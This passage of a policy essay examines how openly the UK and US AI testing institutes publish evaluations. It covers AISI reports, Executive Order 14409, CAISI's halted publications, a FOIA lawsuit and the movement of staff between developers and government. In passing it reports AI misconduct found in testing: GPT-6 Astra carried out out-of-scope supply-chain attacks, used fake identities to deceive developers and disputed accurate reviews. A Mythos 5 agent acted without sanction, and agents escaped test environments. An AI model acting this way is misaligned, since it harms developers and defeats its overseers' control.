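| April 2026, cyber evaluation | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 days | Yes | AISI |
| August 2026, report on unsanctioned internet actions | Claude Mythos 5 | Two to three months | Yes | AISI |
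| 2026, comparison of open and closed models | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, among others | Varies by model | Yes, for the open models | AISI |
| September 2026, simulated supply-chain attacks | GPT-6 Astra | 25 days | Yes | AISI |
| December 2026, Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra | About two weeks and 89 days | Yes | AISI |

This table shows how much AISI and the companies disclosed, but not how much they withheld, because nobody outside has a list of completed tests to compare it with. A report published after a short interval may still be incomplete, and a long interval may only mean that the testers did more work after launch. The official total is also vague. According to Hansard, Narayan was still saying "over 30" in April 2026, six months after he first gave that number to Parliament.

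AISI became more open about which models it had tested. In May 2024 it called the five models in its results Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers could not tell whether these were the latest versions. A hospital choosing a chatbot could learn that safeguards in general were weak, but not whether its own supplier's were. AISI also said it had tested another leading model before its release, but it did not name the model and promised to "share more in due course". The first report to name a model came six months later and covered one that Anthropic had just released.

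The *Frontier AI Trends Report* contained more information but was hard to use against any particular company. The AI Security Institute (AISI) described it as its first public analysis of trends across its tests. AISI reported that its testers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safety rules, but needed several hours for a later generation of models. The government described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement and added that protection "still varies across companies", without saying which companies were behind. Pooled figures also go out of date quickly. AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to under five months, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

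The 2026 reports were more specific. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a small, weakly defended network called The Last Ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the attack had 32 steps and would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. AISI later built harder networks, including Zero Energy, and because the reports gave names, readers could follow the change from April to December.

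The most critical report was about GPT-6 Astra. AISI tested whether the model would go beyond the scope testers had set and carry out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people download. GPT-6 Astra completed such attacks in 29.2% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. The tests took place in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, and AISI warned that the model might have behaved differently because it detected the simulation. AISI still published this unflattering result about OpenAI's flagship model within a month of its launch.

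OpenAI still gave AISI access to its next model after the institute's harsh findings. The company said that AISI had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The Anthropic case is less clear. AISI reported in August that an agent running on Mythos 5 had behaved in unsanctioned ways during a test, and Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 at the start of September. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but American pressure is the better-supported explanation, and Anthropic had already admitted that its agents had escaped test environments and breached other organisations, as IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted. The OpenAI case shows that an evaluator can criticise a developer and keep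 its access, but two cases are too few to show how often criticism leads developers to withhold it.

In its August report, the AI Security Institute (AISI) also disclosed a problem in its own work, because the agent had misbehaved during one of AISI's routine evaluations. On 1 October, AISI published an account of the security changes it had made and the work that remained. This is some evidence that AISI is willing to publish unflattering information about itself.

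The AI Security Institute (AISI) can test open-weight models without negotiating access with their developers, who cannot withdraw it, because anyone can download the files. AISI named two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, when it reported that they performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It would be useful to know whether AISI publishes a larger share of its findings about open models than about closed ones, but that again requires a list of everything it has tested.

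### The case for withholding

Publishing a full report could do harm. An account of how testers got a chatbot to help with a biological weapon also shows others how to do it, and stays dangerous as long as the method works. In some fields, a hostile reader may learn which line of research is promising from the topic of a question alone.

Developers also have legitimate commercial secrets. A test result published before launch may reveal what a company is about to sell and how good it is, and details of its filters could help a competitor as well as an attacker. In January 2026, a member of Parliament noted that Google DeepMind had let AISI test Gemini 3 before release and asked whether four other developers had done the same with their latest models. Narayan answered that the government did not give a "running commentary" on which models AISI was testing or could access, because of "commercial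 and security sensitivities". According to Hansard, he also said that AISI aimed to publish results where possible. In March, when another question asked what information the department held about AISI's assessment of Grok, he repeated that the government did not give a running commentary, according to Parallel Parliament.

Officials did not apply this rule consistently. In September, when newspapers reported that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1, a Cabinet Office spokesperson volunteered that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. The model was already on sale by then, so the disclosure probably did no commercial or security harm, but the same was true of Grok. The government disclosed the test when it needed to defend AISI's standing, almost three weeks before the public learned what AISI had found.

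A more general reason for secrecy is that developers may be less candid if they expect every conversation to be published. They may tell the testers less, put less in writing, or send a weaker version of the model, and AISI would then know less, even if it published everything it knew. This argument is plausible, but it could justify withholding any unwelcome finding, since any such finding might make a company less forthcoming. OpenAI's continued cooperation in 2026, after a critical report that named it, is also evidence against the broadest form of the argument.

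Critics of secrecy can answer most of these objections without asking for dangerous detail. AISI could publish the model's name and version, the test dates, the general method, and a verdict such as "our testers got past the biological safeguards within a day", while leaving out the prompts that worked. The Zero Energy report came close to this. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* gave the number of attempts (12, all successful), the fastest time and the cost of about $50, which would not help an attacker very much. AISI added that the models' abilities "likely exceed" what it had shared. In context, this meant that the test had measured a minimum, not that AISI had withheld the rest.

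The answer doesn't work in every case. A verdict can be dangerous if attackers can learn from it which of several chatbots has the weakest safeguards that week, and an early date can reveal an unannounced product. Both problems shrink with time. Once a model is on sale and its developer has had a fixed period to repair it, trade secrecy is mostly a reason to withhold how the filters work, and danger is mostly a reason to withhold the method. Neither is a good reason to hide that a test took place. When AISI withholds a verdict, it could still say so and give a date for reconsidering.

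### What freedom-of-information law can reach

An outsider who wants more can use the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which lets anyone ask a public authority for information it holds. The Act covers AISI because the institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Not every new science body is covered. When Parliament created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious research, it left that agency outside the Act.

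The department must normally answer within 20 working days, but it can claim many exemptions. For most of them, it must weigh the public interest in secrecy against the public interest in disclosure.

| Section of the Act | Information that the department may withhold | Must it weigh the public interest? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 and 22A | Material it already intends to publish, or results of continuing research whose early release would do harm | Yes |
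| 23 | Anything that comes from, or relates to, the security and intelligence bodies | No |
| 24 | Anything it needs to keep secret to safeguard national security | Yes |
| 27 | Material whose release would harm relations with another state, or that another state gave in confidence | Yes |
| 31 and 38 | Material that would help criminals or endanger people | Yes |
| 35 and 36 | Policy that ministers are still forming, and frank advice | Yes |
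| 41 | Information from an outside party whose release would be an actionable breach of confidence | Not under the Act, but the law of confidence has its own public-interest defence |
| 43 | Trade secrets, and material whose release would harm commercial interests | Yes |

Section 41 would protect a developer's technical documents, but perhaps not AISI's own conclusions or agreements, because it applies only to information that an authority obtained from someone else. In 2006 the Information Tribunal held that Derry City Council, which owned the local airport, had not "obtained" the terms of a contract it had negotiated with the airline Ryanair, and ordered disclosure. By the same reasoning, section 41 might not cover a signed memorandum between AISI and a developer, though the department could still rely on other exemptions, especially the one for commercial harm.

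Section 23 is more of an obstacle because the Act lists GCHQ, which includes the NCSC, as a security body. The more closely AISI works with the NCSC, the more of its files may contain information that can be withheld regardless of the public interest. The department can also refuse to confirm or deny that it holds such information. AISI promises to publish where it can, but under section 22A a sincere plan to report later may justify refusing to release the data now.

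There is no well-known case of a freedom of information request forcing the release of an unpublished AISI result. In the best-known request about AI at the same department, *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, in 2025. Kyle had asked the chatbot, among other things, which podcasts he should appear on. The case shows that the department can release new kinds of records about AI, but it involved neither a developer's secrets nor national security.

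Even a good request could take too long to be useful. After a refusal, the requester must usually ask the department for an internal review, and can then go to the Information Commissioner and after that to a tribunal. Each stage can take months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so by the time a requester wins, few people may still use the model in question. The ruling would help historians, and perhaps later requesters, but it would come too late for a business deciding whether to install the model.

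### The letter of 29 November

AISI's most prominent publication of 2026 began as a private briefing. On Sunday 29 November its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. The next day he quoted their letter to the Liaison Committee, a committee of senior MPs, and asked AISI to publish it that afternoon, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Downing Street posted the four-page letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) the same day.

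In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) focused mostly on AI companies using AI to build their next models. They told Burnham they believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but that they "remain highly uncertain". According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed the techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

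Inc. Russia, a business magazine, described the evidence in more detail. The directors drew on AISI's three years of research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research groups. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents that produced nearly six eight-hour working days of output each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic's Claude, under human supervision, did most of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. If models write more code than people can check, companies will have to use other models to check it, and any errors those models miss could carry over into the next generation of models.

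The directors also identified a gap in AISI's method. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. Testing shortly before launch would be too late for the models that are released and would never happen for the rest. The directors planned to propose voluntary standards for monitoring and for openness about automated research. They acknowledged that shortages of computing power or data might slow progress, and that many of their figures were the developers' internal estimates. Anthropic had already published its 26% figure in September. The letter was therefore more valuable as a written record of government officials' judgement, and their doubts about it, than as a source of statistics.

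Publication had the immediate benefit of letting MPs, journalists and rival experts compare the prime minister's warning with the advice he had received, including the words "highly uncertain", which a politician seeking headlines might have left out. They could also ask why the directors proposed voluntary standards when they believed the danger was so serious. Confidential briefings rarely get this kind of scrutiny, and almost never within a day.

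But Burnham had his own reasons to publish. He had just made AI the main theme of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and wanted other countries to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and the letter supported his case. One principle he proposed was that developers should tell governments and the public about risks, but he did not announce a matching rule for AISI's advice to ministers. Nobody outside government knows whether the institute had sent earlier letters, or what was in them. If its directors had written that his compact would not work, or that a company with a government contract had misled their testers, Burnham could have kept the letter to himself, and officials could readily have cited section 35 to refuse requests to see it.

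## Political control and classified testing in the United States

Andy Burnham published his evaluators' letter, though he could have kept it private. In 2026, by contrast, the White House gave security agencies the leading role in testing AI models for cyber risk, kept the rules of the new process from the public, and reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. A published order and court filings document the new process fairly well, but accounts of what White House officials told CAISI come mostly from reporters' anonymous sources.

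### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. His administration had revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day in office and opposed most new oversight since. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, the administration changed course because new models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could find and exploit serious software flaws without human help.

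Trump gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

The benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models, measures "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model that reaches a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides whether a model qualifies. The director first consults the National Cyber Director, who heads the White House office for cybersecurity policy, and several other officials.

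Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other outsider gets the model, under confidentiality and nondisclosure rules. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", outside organisations that may use the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when these partners get access, so the public launch may come much later.

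Developers do not have to take part, and the order explicitly creates no power to require a licence. It also sets out no procedure for handling a model that the NSA considers too dangerous to release. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they do not have to report anything to the public.

The order does not mention CAISI. The departments need only consult its parent, NIST, through the Commerce Secretary. The benchmark also leaves out biological weapons, which CAISI tests for. Under the order, the NSA shares responsibility for the benchmark with the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that defends federal networks. But the administration has cut the cybersecurity agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research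 institute. The NSA will therefore probably have even more influence than the order gives it.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI had been publishing useful comparisons of named models. In September 2025, for example, it reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were much easier to hijack than leading American ones.

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to halt such publications while agencies carried out the order. The report, which Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cites people familiar with the matter. CAISI kept testing models and sharing its results inside the government.

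The same unnamed people said that White House officials had made CAISI take down its announcement of the May testing agreements. This removed an official statement that outsiders could have quoted back to the government, although it did not keep the agreements secret, because news organisations had already reported them.

The Journal's sources also described a quarrel inside the administration, saying that some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had given a new group work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said on the record that the "entire administration is working closely together" and praised Cairncross. She did not address the halt in the quoted statement.

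If the halt was meant to last only while agencies built the new process, it should have ended around 1 August, when their 60 days ran out, but it continued. Members of Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped, and CAISI was still not publishing in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), which ABC News also carried. The lack of published reports is the best-supported part of this account because outsiders can check it. The explanation still depends on anonymous accounts, because no answer to Congress appears to be public.

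The Associated Press also reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not name. Two former government officials described the request on condition of anonymity. CAISI had no permanent director who could resist the arrangement or formalise it. The White House had removed a new director within days in April, his successor had resigned, and the head of NIST was filling in.

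The arrangement is hard to oversee because it is informal. If Trump had formally moved CAISI into the White House, he would have had to issue some document, and Congress could have asked who now approved its findings. Instead, CAISI still formally belongs to the Commerce Department, while instructions may come from elsewhere. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but there are also no recent reports that outsiders could check for signs of it.

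### Rules that only companies could read

The government was deciding who could use particular models before the framework was ready. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, sent Anthropic a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. This account comes from *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes authoritarian uses of government power. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 before the bureau lifted its controls on 30 June. The government did not publish their names or its reasons for choosing them. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

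On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete but would not say what it contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). According to Protect Democracy, the official reportedly added that the government would not share something with everyone just because it was unclassified.

The next day, officials went through the framework with companies they had invited. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), citing three unnamed sources, reported that the White House planned to show it only to participating companies. The June order did not require publication. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gave a rough outline based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. They said the framework applied to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, left out open models,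 and did not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

This secrecy could weaken the scheme. Some in the industry feared that firms left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew too little about, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Firms unsure whether their models are covered may also not realize they should ask.

### The records lawsuit

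The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the American counterpart of the British law, lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. On 7 August, Protect Democracy used FOIA to request the framework from four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau.

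Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) covered the framework's text, the companies that had joined or been considered, and the legal authority for it. It also covered the terms, companies and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse announced in July through which government and industry share newly found software flaws. The group did not ask for the classified benchmark or CAISI's unpublished assessments, so even if the government released everything requested, the public would learn how it reviews models but not what it found.

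The agencies gave the group little at first. The cyber office replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources. The science office told the group to resubmit its request by another route. Commerce and the Treasury did not answer the request for faster handling within the ten days the law allows.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington. It argued that the information would be out of date within weeks, because each new model passed through a review that outsiders could not see. Congress was also about to decide whether to renew the legal protections that GOLD EAGLE depended on. In its proposed order, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the judge to order a full search by 15 September and release of the records by 30 September.

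The two sides instead agreed in September that Protect Democracy would narrow its request. It dropped its demand for records of every company that had joined, been invited or been considered, but still wanted the framework, the GOLD EAGLE terms that companies had received, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. Despite the agreement, the government declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

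The cyber office refused the request on 30 October in a letter on behalf of all four agencies. The letter came with a Vaughn index (named after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, 1973), which lists each withheld record and the reason for withholding it, so that the requester and the judge can test those reasons. Protect Democracy posted both documents. The fullest account of them is *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a website that reports on AI lawsuits and incidents. The government reportedly withheld all 30 records, 60 pages in total.

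| Withheld material | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", a Word document | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners cleared for early access | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

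The public learned from this index that the framework is only seven pages long. On 25 June, five weeks before the date on the finished framework, officials began telling companies which partners they had cleared, so they started selecting partners before the rules were final. The government also explained that it drew the list of partners from confidential customer lists sent to the cyber office. This suggests that developers put forward their own customers and officials approved some or all of them, although the index does not describe how officials chose.

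Protect Democracy had asked what law allowed the government to run the two programmes. Oddly, the entry on legal authority cites a draft order written nine days before Trump signed the final one. Officials may never have written a separate legal justification, or they may have discussed the legal basis in records outside the search. The entry does not show that the programmes are unlawful, since a president may not need a statute to offer companies a voluntary review.

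Most of the information Protect Democracy sought is still missing. The index does not identify the companies, the covered models or the partners, or indicate what developers are asked to do under the framework. It lists nothing described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed up to 6 November, and no later ruling appears to have been reported.

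### What the exemptions cover

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified for reasons of national defence or foreign policy. In its letter, the government claims that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". This claim is hard to reconcile with the official who reportedly treated the framework as unclassified in August, and with the June order, which called for a classified benchmark but did not mention classifying the framework.

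The official may have spoken imprecisely, or parts of the text may reveal something about the benchmark. Officials may also have classified the document later. President Obama's 2009 order on classification allowed them to classify a record after someone had requested it, but only if a senior official took part and considered each document separately. A judge can read a disputed record in private to check a claim that it is classified, though judges usually defer to the government on national security.

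Exemption 3 applies when another law requires secrecy. Here the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to report threats by promising to keep what they share confidential. That law protects "cyber threat indicators", such as the traces an attacker leaves, and "defensive measures", such as a way of blocking the attack. Neither a procedure written by officials nor a list of approved customers obviously fits either category. The government may have a better argument than the short entries in the index suggest, but it will have to explain the connection.

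Exemption 5 protects internal papers that an opponent could not normally obtain in a lawsuit. The government invokes it for advice to the president, discussion before a decision, and confidential legal advice. The White House has broadly used the privilege for presidential advice. In November, the Justice Department cited that privilege in refusing to release a memo by then Attorney General Pam Bondi on whether Trump could accept a jet from Qatar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration invokes executive privilege* (2026). A White House official called the refusal standard procedure for memos from cabinet secretaries.

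Exemption 5 fits the draft executive order well, because officials wrote the order before Trump had decided. It fits the framework less well, because the White House had called the framework complete and officials had gone through it with companies. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users*, a 2001 case about water rights, the Supreme Court refused to treat papers that a department had exchanged with Native American tribes as internal, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests. AI developers are also pursuing their own interests, but Protect Democracy would still have to show that the companies saw the withheld document or something very close to it.

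The government claims that the messages about trusted partners also fall under Exemption 4 because they contain confidential commercial information. A developer has a reason to hide its customer list from competitors. But when the government chooses from that list who gets a powerful model first, keeping the list confidential also hides the government's decision from the public. In this case, close cooperation with developers reduces what the public can learn, even if nobody meant to hide anything.

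One valid exemption is enough to keep a passage secret, so Protect Democracy would have to defeat all three exemption claims to obtain the whole framework. However, agencies must release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the protected parts, and the government says the 60 pages contain no such part. This is a bold claim, since some of the framework presumably repeats steps that Trump had already published in his order.

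### Security need, political control or industry capture

Some of the secrecy has a sound security reason. Hickok (2026) criticises the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but acknowledges that an adversary who knew the benchmark could work out which attack methods the American government can and cannot detect. Naming the trusted partners could also help a thief, who might find it easier to steal an unreleased model from a small utility company than from the developer.

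Security needs explain the rest less well. They give no obvious reason to hide the steps of a voluntary review or to delete an announcement that newspapers had already covered, and they do not explain a halt to all of CAISI's assessments. AISI published cyber findings about Mythos in April and GPT-6 Astra in September without giving attackers instructions. The administration could justify editing American reports on cyberattack, because a frank assessment of a model's ability to attack might hint at what the NSA can do with it, but this would hardly justify silence on every subject CAISI studies.

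Political control fits the events at CAISI better. Officials under the president reportedly stopped its publications, had its announcement removed and asked its staff to report to them. These reports rely on unnamed sources, but they agree with one another and with what outsiders can observe. Political control does not rule out a security motive, since Cairncross may have taken charge because he sincerely believed that publication was dangerous. Presidents are entitled to direct executive agencies, and voters can hold them responsible for how they do it, but this is much harder when the White House gives its instructions privately and nobody publishes the findings.

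The evidence for industry capture is weaker. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives had argued that a longer period of early access would slow product releases. The final order set a limit of 30 days. The order also told officials to design the framework "with AI developers". Developers could then read rules that their customers and critics could not. Protect Democracy's request also cited a Wall Street Journal report on Trump's close interest in companies' political donations. His interest is a reason to ask how officials choose trusted partners, but it does not connect any donation to a decision about a model.

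OpenAI's support for CAISI does not fit a simple account of capture, in which the companies would want their public examiner silenced and OpenAI would welcome the halt. OpenAI had discussed with officials the importance of preserving CAISI's power, according to the Journal's unnamed sources. In the week Trump signed the order, it also openly called for CAISI to get more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told reporters that CAISI was capable of sophisticated testing and had good relationships with leading companies.

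This was not necessarily a defence of public scrutiny, because CAISI was a familiar partner that helped companies improve their products, while national security officials might judge a model too risky and delay its launch. Still, the events do not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because there is no public evidence that any developer asked for CAISI's reports to stop or for the framework to stay secret. The Commerce directive that took two Anthropic products off the market is also hard to explain as a favour to industry as a whole.

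Some developers could benefit from the secrecy without having caused it. Companies invited to the August briefing knew what the government wanted, while their competitors had to guess. If later records showed that the invited companies had asked officials to exclude those competitors, the case for capture would be much stronger.

### The argument over an unclassified summary

Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the framework was still evolving as the technology changed, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, thought there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark. But he saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

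Chilson's distinction appeals to people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours lighter regulation, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to release the framework "baffling" (Fortune, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

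An unclassified summary could describe how a developer enters the process, who decides, how long each stage takes, how officials choose trusted partners, and whether a rejected company can appeal, without disclosing test questions. Possible changes to the framework are a weak reason not to publish a summary, because the government could date each version and release the next one when it was ready. NIST often publishes drafts for comment before finalizing them.

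The argument is harder to make if the summary also includes results. If the government announced which models had and had not reached the threshold, an outsider could compare their scores on public tests and estimate where the secret threshold lay. A developer might then train its next model to stop just short of it. The government could reduce this risk by publishing results late, or by reporting only how many models it had reviewed and how many it had designated. Congress could still tell from those two numbers whether the government was designating one model in ten or nearly all of them.

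Besides the missing summary, Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. She also wrote that it left no way to obtain information through freedom-of-information requests. That overstates the problem, because a president cannot suspend the Freedom of Information Act by executive order, and Protect Democracy's suit did produce the index. But in the twelve weeks after its request, the group received only descriptions of the records.

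A summary would let people dispute the rules, but they would still have to trust the NSA to apply them equally to favoured and disfavoured companies. Checking that requires someone outside the agencies who can read the classified results. Auditors or members of Congress with security clearances could do this without publishing the benchmark. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants to go further and put oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", Nolan reported. CAISI was already a civilian agency when its reports stopped, so a new agency would also need a legally protected right to publish.

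## Staff who move between developers and government

Even with a legal right to publish, officials would still have to judge which findings are serious enough to report. Some of these officials used to work for the companies they now test, and some may go to work for them later.

### How a career can bias a judgement

Shares are the most obvious problem. Staff who leave a developer often keep stock, and an official who owns part of Anthropic loses money if a damning report lowers the company's value. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by spring 2026. At that valuation, a $100,000 stake from early 2023 would have grown to more than $22 million, before accounting for dilution from new shares. A register of holdings would show the conflict, and selling the shares removes it. But an employee of a private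 company may need its permission to sell, so someone trying to end a tie to a developer may first have to ask it for a favour.

Employees can also leave before their shares vest, which means they never own them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 over safety, told Axios that he left two months before vesting and had nothing more to gain from the company's valuation. He was not joining the government, but a recruit who also left before vesting would have no shares to sell.

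Hope of a future job is harder to detect, because an official can go easy on a possible employer without either of them mentioning a job. Comparing how an official treated the company that later hired her with how her colleagues treated the same company would give better evidence than a single lenient report, which is not proof by itself. Governments respond by imposing waiting periods after officials leave and by requiring officials to disclose job talks and step back from related work (recusal).

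Staff who move from a developer to government can remain loyal to their former employer even after selling all their shares in it. A tester may accept an explanation from a former colleague she trusts that she would question from a stranger. Drafts would reveal this if she accepted more corrections from her former employer than from other companies, but outsiders don't see the drafts. The usual remedy is to recuse staff from work on their former employer for a year or two. However, there are so few leading developers that a senior tester who cannot work on one of them misses much of the job.

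People from the same laboratories may also share assumptions about which risks matter. They might worry about biological weapons and loss of control, and think less about fraud or discrimination. These assumptions can as easily make them harsher on developers as more lenient. Comparing an institute's research agenda with those of outside critics would show a difference in priorities, but not who was right. Staff assumptions may not explain the difference either, since in AISI's case ministers chose to drop bias and free speech. Conflict-of-interest rules do not cover assumptions, so the practical remedy is to hire people from different backgrounds.

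Confidentiality duties can continue after someone has left a developer and sold their shares. A former employee may know that her old company skipped a test and be unable to tell her new colleagues in government. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it. Colleagues can't tell from someone's silence in a meeting that an agreement restricts them, so a government employer would have to ask recruits for copies of their agreements. It could then assign other people to the subjects those recruits cannot discuss. The same problem arises when an official who has seen several developers' secrets goes to work for one of them.

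### Who has moved

Official biographies and public announcements document the best-known moves.

| Person | Role in or near government | Tie to a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | AISI's chief technology officer; the Prime Minister's AI adviser from August 2025 | Led governance work at OpenAI until 2023 |
| Geoffrey Irving | AISI research director, later chief scientist, from 2024 | Led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind |
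| Ian Hogarth | AISI's chair | Early investor in Anthropic; sold his stake |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety at the American institute from 2024 | Led a safety team at OpenAI until 2021 |
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the American institute, until February 2025 | Joined Anthropic in 2025 |
| Collin Burns | Chosen to direct CAISI in April 2026, then removed | Researcher at OpenAI, then Anthropic |
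| Logan Graham | Special adviser when Boris Johnson was prime minister | Leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which probes its models for dangers |
| Rishi Sunak | The prime minister who founded AISI | Adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft from October 2025 |
| Matt Clifford | Former AI adviser to the Prime Minister; chair of the research agency ARIA | Joined Anthropic in September 2026 |

The table over-represents famous people. Neither institute appears to publish where its ordinary technical staff came from or went next, so outsiders cannot calculate how often testers join the companies they tested. The Britons in the table who went to developers had worked at the centre of government, not in AISI's testing teams. Irving, who ran research at AISI, announced in *Reflections on AISI* (Irving 2026) that he was leaving for family reasons and would start a nonprofit.

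Not every leader came from a developer. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director until 2026, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. In *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, Transformer interpreted his arrival as cementing the institute's focus on national security, so he presumably brought different shared assumptions from those of leaders who came from developers.

Jade Leung left OpenAI in 2023 to join AISI, according to Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. Two years later Keir Starmer, then prime minister, made her his AI adviser. The official notice, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), describes her task as helping Britain "unlock the benefits" of advanced AI and prepare for its effects. She would report directly to the prime minister and the science secretary, and split her time between Downing Street and AISI.

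This let AISI's evidence reach the Prime Minister quickly, which is valuable when officials have only days to react to a new model. It also meant that the same person helped to test the companies' products and advised on a growth plan that depended on them, which would be awkward even for someone who had never worked at a developer. The notice did not mention OpenAI or state whether she still had a financial interest in it, although AISI named OpenAI in its biography of her. None of this is evidence that she favoured anyone. It is unclear from public notices whether Andy Burnham kept her as adviser when he replaced Starmer.

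Hogarth's finances are better documented. He sold his Anthropic stake after joining, and told the New York Times that with a mortgage to pay this "wasn't a trivial decision at all". Anthropic's value has since risen so much that he may have given up a very large gain.

### Why the institutes hire these people

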